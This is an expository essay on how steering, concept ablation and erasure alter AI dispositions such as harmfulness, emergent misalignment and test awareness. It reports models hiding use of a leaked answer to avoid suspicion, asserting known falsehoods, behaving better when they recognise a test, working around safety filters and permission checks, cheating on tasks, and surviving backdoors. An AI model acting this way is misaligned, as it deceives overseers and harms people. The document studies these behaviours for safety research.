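Zhao and Gordon's theorem shows how bad it would be to remove all information about harmfulness from the activations of a model that has to refuse harmful requests. Any rule based only on those activations would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. A model that refuses 98 percent of harmful requests would also refuse 98 percent of harmless ones. Its two error rates, 2 and 98 percent, would add up to 100 percent, and no other such rule could lower the sum. A bank that wants equal treatment wants no gap between groups' approval rates, whereas an AI developer wants the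 gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to be close to 100 percentage points.

Complete erasure still makes sense when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with the cybersecurity knowledge in Shone and Dunlap's tests. For most unsafe dispositions, though, the developer wants the model to keep its knowledge of harm but lose the inclination to cause it. That is easier if the model represents the two separately.

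### Knowing about harm and acting on it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting tokens. The informative cases were harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused.

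Each place yields its own steering direction, and steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal, which is good evidence that this direction represents a judgement about the request rather than just a push towards refusing. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". This is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the steering could have produced it whatever the model's judgement was.

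*HARC* (2026) found the same structure in five model families, although the angle between the two directions varied by layer. The judgement also seems more stable than the behaviour. When *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. The paper used this signal to detect unsafe prompts, which would have been impossible if harmfulness had been erased. On prompts that tried to persuade the model to comply, the detector was right 75 percent of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model built for this purpose.

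Anthropic suppressed and strengthened a feature that represents unsafe and risky code in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it described in an April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). In one coding session, the model was searching the computer for login credentials. Suppressing the feature stopped the search because the idea no longer arose, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Deleting a single feature can therefore remove both the idea of an action and the warning against it.

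A model that knows a rule may still break it. In a rare case, an earlier version of the same model had instructions to solve a problem without opening the database entries that held the solution, but an overly broad search revealed the answer by accident. The model submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes followed instructions to assert that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its written reasoning that this was false. Better knowledge would not have prevented either failure, and erasing the knowledge would only have made them harder to detect.

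### Steering during training

Many attempts to change a disposition concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas too. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers, such as advice to self-harm, to everyday questions.

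One remedy is to steer the finished model away from the bad trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) instead proposes steering towards the trait during fine-tuning and stopping afterwards. To find the direction, engineers have the model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer at one layer. During fine-tuning, engineers add this vector to every activation at that layer, as in ordinary steering.

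Adding an evil vector during training can prevent the model from becoming evil. Suppose a model is normally at position 0 along the evil direction, and the bad training data fit best at position 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model is at 3. If the engineer instead adds a vector that moves the model to 3 from the start, the data already fit, so training doesn't move the weights in that direction. When the engineer removes the vector after training, the model is back at 0.

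Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this independently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four collections of subtly bad answers and then asked it questions unrelated to the training data. The table shows the share of answers that a language model rated as clearly misaligned but coherent. The last two columns give the same share for questions from the field the model was trained in.

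| Training data | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, preventive steering | Same field, ordinary training | Same field, preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Preventive steering reduced misalignment on general questions by 96.6 percent on average and made the answers more coherent, though each figure comes from a single training run. The steered model still learned to write insecure code when trained on it, but it mostly did not learn to give bad legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues count the legal advice result against the method, since a customer might want a narrowly flawed model for research, but most developers would probably welcome it.

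The effect on useful learning depended on the kind of training. When the model learned from example answers, preventive steering did no clear damage. In algebra with swapped operators, where a plus sign might mean division, accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary training. On questions about Faroese texts, it rose from 41.6 to 48.8 percent. Kaczér and colleagues say this agrees with Chen and colleagues' results. But they tested few benign tasks, so these results are weak evidence about general ability.

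The results were different for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Without the evil vector, training raised the mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 66.3 to 90.7 percent. With the vector added at strength 1, accuracy ended at 66.0 percent, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3 percent. This may be because the model learns from answers it wrote under the vector's influence, whereas steering does not affect example answers. The model was also smaller than the one in the other tests, so strength 5 may have disrupted it more.

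Steering after training seems to remove less misalignment than preventive steering. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment by about 85 percent by steering sparse autoencoder features in a finished model, according to Kaczér and colleagues. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the finished model towards honesty lowered it to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method. These comparisons are not quite fair, because the models and data differ, and steering towards honesty does not target misalignment directly. Preventive steering does have a clear practical advantage, because the finished model runs on unaltered activations. This avoids the side effects of steering each answer, though not those of the changed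 training.

Methods that don't use a steering vector can do nearly as well. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary instruction data equal to 5 percent of the training set. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. This reduced misalignment by 94.3 percent and preserved what the model learned about its training subject, though its answers were less coherent than with preventive steering. Kaczér and colleagues consider this the best method overall.

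About nine tenths of the misalignment disappeared when training penalised Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's outputs, the quantity that Langbridge and colleagues use to measure data damage. But the model then scored at most 1 percent on the swapped operators, compared with 30 to 38 percent after ordinary training. The penalty discourages every change in behaviour, including those that training is supposed to produce.

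### Removing a concept only while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning looks like the opposite of preventive steering, because it deletes the unwanted directions during training instead of adding them. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a model normally and look at how its activations changed. They break these changes down into a few main directions, or into sparse autoencoder features, and read the texts that activate each one most strongly. Some are most active on text about crime, violence or secrets. They then repeat the training, projecting those directions out of the activations at every step.

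When a direction is deleted during training, weight changes that act only through that direction can no longer improve the model's fit to the data, so any improvement has to come from other changes. Preventive steering also removes the benefit of those weight changes, by adding the shift they would have produced. This would explain why the two methods have similar effects, though neither group tested the explanation.

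The deletion happens only during training, so the finished model can still represent crime and violence and keeps the knowledge it needs to refuse. Concept erasure such as LEACE would leave the finished model with less information about these topics.

When trained on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 18 times fewer misaligned answers with concept ablation than with ordinary fine-tuning, and Mistral-Small-24B gave 6 times fewer. Both still learned to write insecure code. The method might have worked by making the model learn less, so kh4dien and colleagues compared it with training on fewer examples. At the same level of insecure code, the models trained with concept ablation were much less misaligned than those trained on fewer examples. Deleting random directions, or the most prominent ones regardless of their meaning, helped less than deleting the ones the researchers picked.

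Another test resembles a fairness problem. The model had to choose the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the correct pronoun also matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In the test sentences, the stereotypical pronoun was wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the stereotype. Deleting features for gender and profession during training greatly improved its accuracy. In some cases across this and similar tasks, accuracy rose from near 0 to near 100 percent.

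Concept ablation failed on a task that required the model to distinguish a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for the two. The method also takes a lot of manual work. kh4dien and colleagues say that examples of good behaviour would probably fix emergent misalignment better when they are available, and that concept ablation is meant for cases where nobody can supply them.

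### Making harm easier to read

COCA ("concept concentration") changes the training data instead of the activations. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote the model's example answers so that each names any unsafe concepts in the request, checks them, and then refuses or helps. They expected this to concentrate information about harm in a few directions, where linear methods could act on it.

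They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B with LoFiT, which learns vectors to add to selected activations. The table shows how often the model did not refuse six kinds of adversarial prompt, and its average accuracy on five mathematics and coding tests.

| Method | Adversarial prompts that succeeded | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary data | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 10.4% | 44.3% |
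| Representation rerouting | 7.8% | 44.1% |
| Affine concept editing | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| Conditional activation steering | 40.5% | 43.9% |

COCA cut the success rate of adversarial prompts by more than three quarters without lowering the model's ability. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it also reduced needless refusals from 32.8 to 21.2 percent. Affine concept editing, which changes the refusal direction without any training, stopped about as many adversarial prompts but left the model almost useless for mathematics and coding. Representation rerouting, which trains a model to scramble its activations for harmful requests, did slightly better than COCA with LoFiT against adversarial prompts and about as well in mathematics and coding. Yang and colleagues object that the retrained model's answers to harmful requests are often incoherent.

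Yang and colleagues describe COCA as a way to erase harmful concepts, but the model learns to state those concepts explicitly and base its refusal on them. In a plot of the activations, harmful and helpful prompts were further apart after COCA than before, which a fairness researcher would call a failed repair. When Yang's team replaced the specific concepts in the training data with one generic phrase about ethical guidelines, adversarial prompts of every kind succeeded more often. The gain therefore seems to come from better recognition of harm, and the experiments do not show that erasure contributed much.

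Their theoretical argument for COCA is also doubtful. They state that if an attribute is not independent of the activations, the least disruptive way to remove it completely is to send every activation to the same point, which destroys all other information. But suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, and only the first depends on whether the request is harmful. Setting the first number to its average removes the attribute completely, moves the activations less, and leaves the second number intact.

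### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Developers judge a model's dispositions by testing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In this case, safety and fairness have the same aim, because a developer wants conduct that does not depend on whether the model is being tested, just as a fair lender wants decisions that do not depend on an applicant's sex.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to measure the dependence. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. More than 80 percent of the model's answers mentioned that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then steered against 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".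 The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as a prompt announcing a fictional scenario and a prompt announcing a real one.

All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9 percent of the scenarios and usually in 5 percent or fewer. Steering along ten random features of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model is probably not enough to cause them. That comparison is less convincing for the four directions from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not match their lengths to the random ones. The highest rate may also be partly due to chance, since it is the highest of 14 results.

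In one scenario, the model without steering refused to destroy incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal, but adds that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

In scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misaligned actions from none to one or a few in 50, but in scenarios about financial crime there were none with or without suppression. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of the model, and suppressing some directions made that version misbehave more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests, but that other improvements also contributed.

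Later models showed a narrower effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that suppression mainly made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview responded in much the same way. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, even in real use. In that case, suppression removes information the model needs, and the experiment exaggerates the danger.

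Adding the same vector everywhere leaves tests as easy to tell from real use as before, so this steering isn't a repair in the fairness sense either. It is useful for seeing what the model does when it is less aware of a test, but it doesn't make the model's behavior independent of whether it is being tested.

### Labels for a disposition

Nobody has a reliable record of which answers a model meant to be deceptive, so engineers rely on substitutes, such as answers that a model wrote under instructions to be evil, or the verdicts of another model. Random errors in these labels do surprisingly little harm. Suppose a share $a$ of the examples labelled deceptive really are deceptive, and a share $b$ of those labelled honest. If the errors have nothing to do with the activations otherwise, the difference between the two labelled averages is

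$$(a-b)\,(m_1-m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the true averages for deceptive and honest answers. With $a=0.7$ and $b=0.2$, the steering vector is half as long as it should be but points in the right direction. Linear erasure even works in full, because making the labelled averages equal makes the true averages equal too. Finding the direction as precisely takes about four times as much data.

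Systematic errors are more serious. If a model behaves honestly whenever it detects a test, the examples labelled honest will contain more tests than those labelled dishonest, and the vector will partly represent being tested. Measures of test awareness are unreliable. Anthropic looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview with a direction computed from prompt pairs and with a tool that translates activations into words, and the two agreed only weakly.

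One label can also miss a problem that another would catch. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found 15 cases in which fine-tuning had made a model misaligned, less truthful or both, but only 5 of these involved both. In the experiment with risky financial advice, steering raised Llama's score on an honesty test from 46.2 to at least 74.6 percent, above the 56.3 percent it scored before the bad training. A developer who measured only honesty would have thought the model was fixed, although at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

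Supporters of concept ablation have a partial answer, because their method needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour. Instead, a person interprets what training changed inside the model, labelling directions rather than answers. This may be easier, since there are far fewer directions to label.

### Rare behaviour and unseen situations

Unsafe behaviour can be much rarer than the small subgroups that make fairness repair difficult. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks, or starting helper agents without such checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. Collecting 100 natural examples would take more than a million completions, and those examples might involve several mechanisms.

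A test can also miss a disposition that rarely shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios, but a model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time would get the same result about once in 20 attempts. Some dispositions may not appear in any ordinary test. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a back door, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

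Engineers can respond by producing the unsafe behaviour on purpose. Kaczér and colleagues derived an evil vector from role-play, yet it prevented misalignment from training on bad legal and medical advice. They also used misaligned models to choose extra training data, which worked for insecure code even when those models had been trained only on the other three fields. Both results suggest that different kinds of misbehaviour share some internal mechanisms.

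Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that this mechanism doesn't explain all misbehaviour. Some kinds, such as cheating on tasks, became more common during the later stages of training. The researchers found it hard to trace the increase to particular features, but in some cases they traced it to training data that had rewarded very similar actions. A general vector for evil might do little against a habit learned this way.

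### Dispositions that return

A removed disposition can come back within a single answer. If an engineer deletes a direction at one layer, later layers may rebuild it from what remains, such as nonlinear traces of the attribute or the activations of other tokens. Refitting the classifier in the LEACE experiment on professions had a similar effect. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get around their deletions if the directions they chose are "leaky". Even a perfect deletion might lead the model to learn some other undesirable behaviour.

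Further training can also undo a change. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but that it reappeared after very little training without the penalty. Bad behaviour can persist through further training too. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a round of benign training lowered a model's misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, and that steering lowered it less.

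Changing a model's inclination while keeping its knowledge has a drawback. A model that still represents harm can learn either to refuse or to comply without having to learn what harm is. Reports that the harmfulness signal stays stable under bad training are consistent with this, since only the link between that signal and refusal had to change.

Developers can repeat their safety tests after every round of training, but a vector computed before a round may no longer have the same effect. In Claude Mythos Preview, the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed later in training. In the financial-advice experiment, however, a vector from the original Llama still made the misaligned version more honest. Developers can also stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that in most cases this avoided emergent misalignment completely while keeping over 90 percent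 of performance on the training task. Adversarial prompts could still bring some of the misalignment back, though no more than in models trained on secure code.

### Severe failures

An average failure rate can hide the rare failures that cause the most harm. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 answers each cause 1 unit of harm, and one more causes 1,000. Halving the minor failures lowers the share of harmful answers from 1.01 to 0.51 percent, but total harm falls only from 1,100 to 1,050 units. Unfair decisions can also cause severe harm, as when a model misses a cancer. But a bad loan decision usually affects one applicant, whereas an AI agent that controls industrial equipment could harm many people with one action. With one direction in its representations suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a fictional mine at full production after learning that the mine's waste was poisoning villagers.

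A large relative reduction can also leave many failures. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, an average of 0.75 percent of answers were still misaligned after preventive steering, compared with 0.08 percent before fine-tuning. At that higher rate, 7,500 answers per million would be misaligned.

Better reporting solves part of this problem. Kaczér and colleagues count the answers that score below a fixed limit instead of averaging scores, so good answers cannot offset a very bad one. After suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the worst cases of deception as well as the average, and found none rated above 4 out of 10.

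No score can determine how much weight a few serious incidents deserve. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less on average than Mythos 5. But Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.
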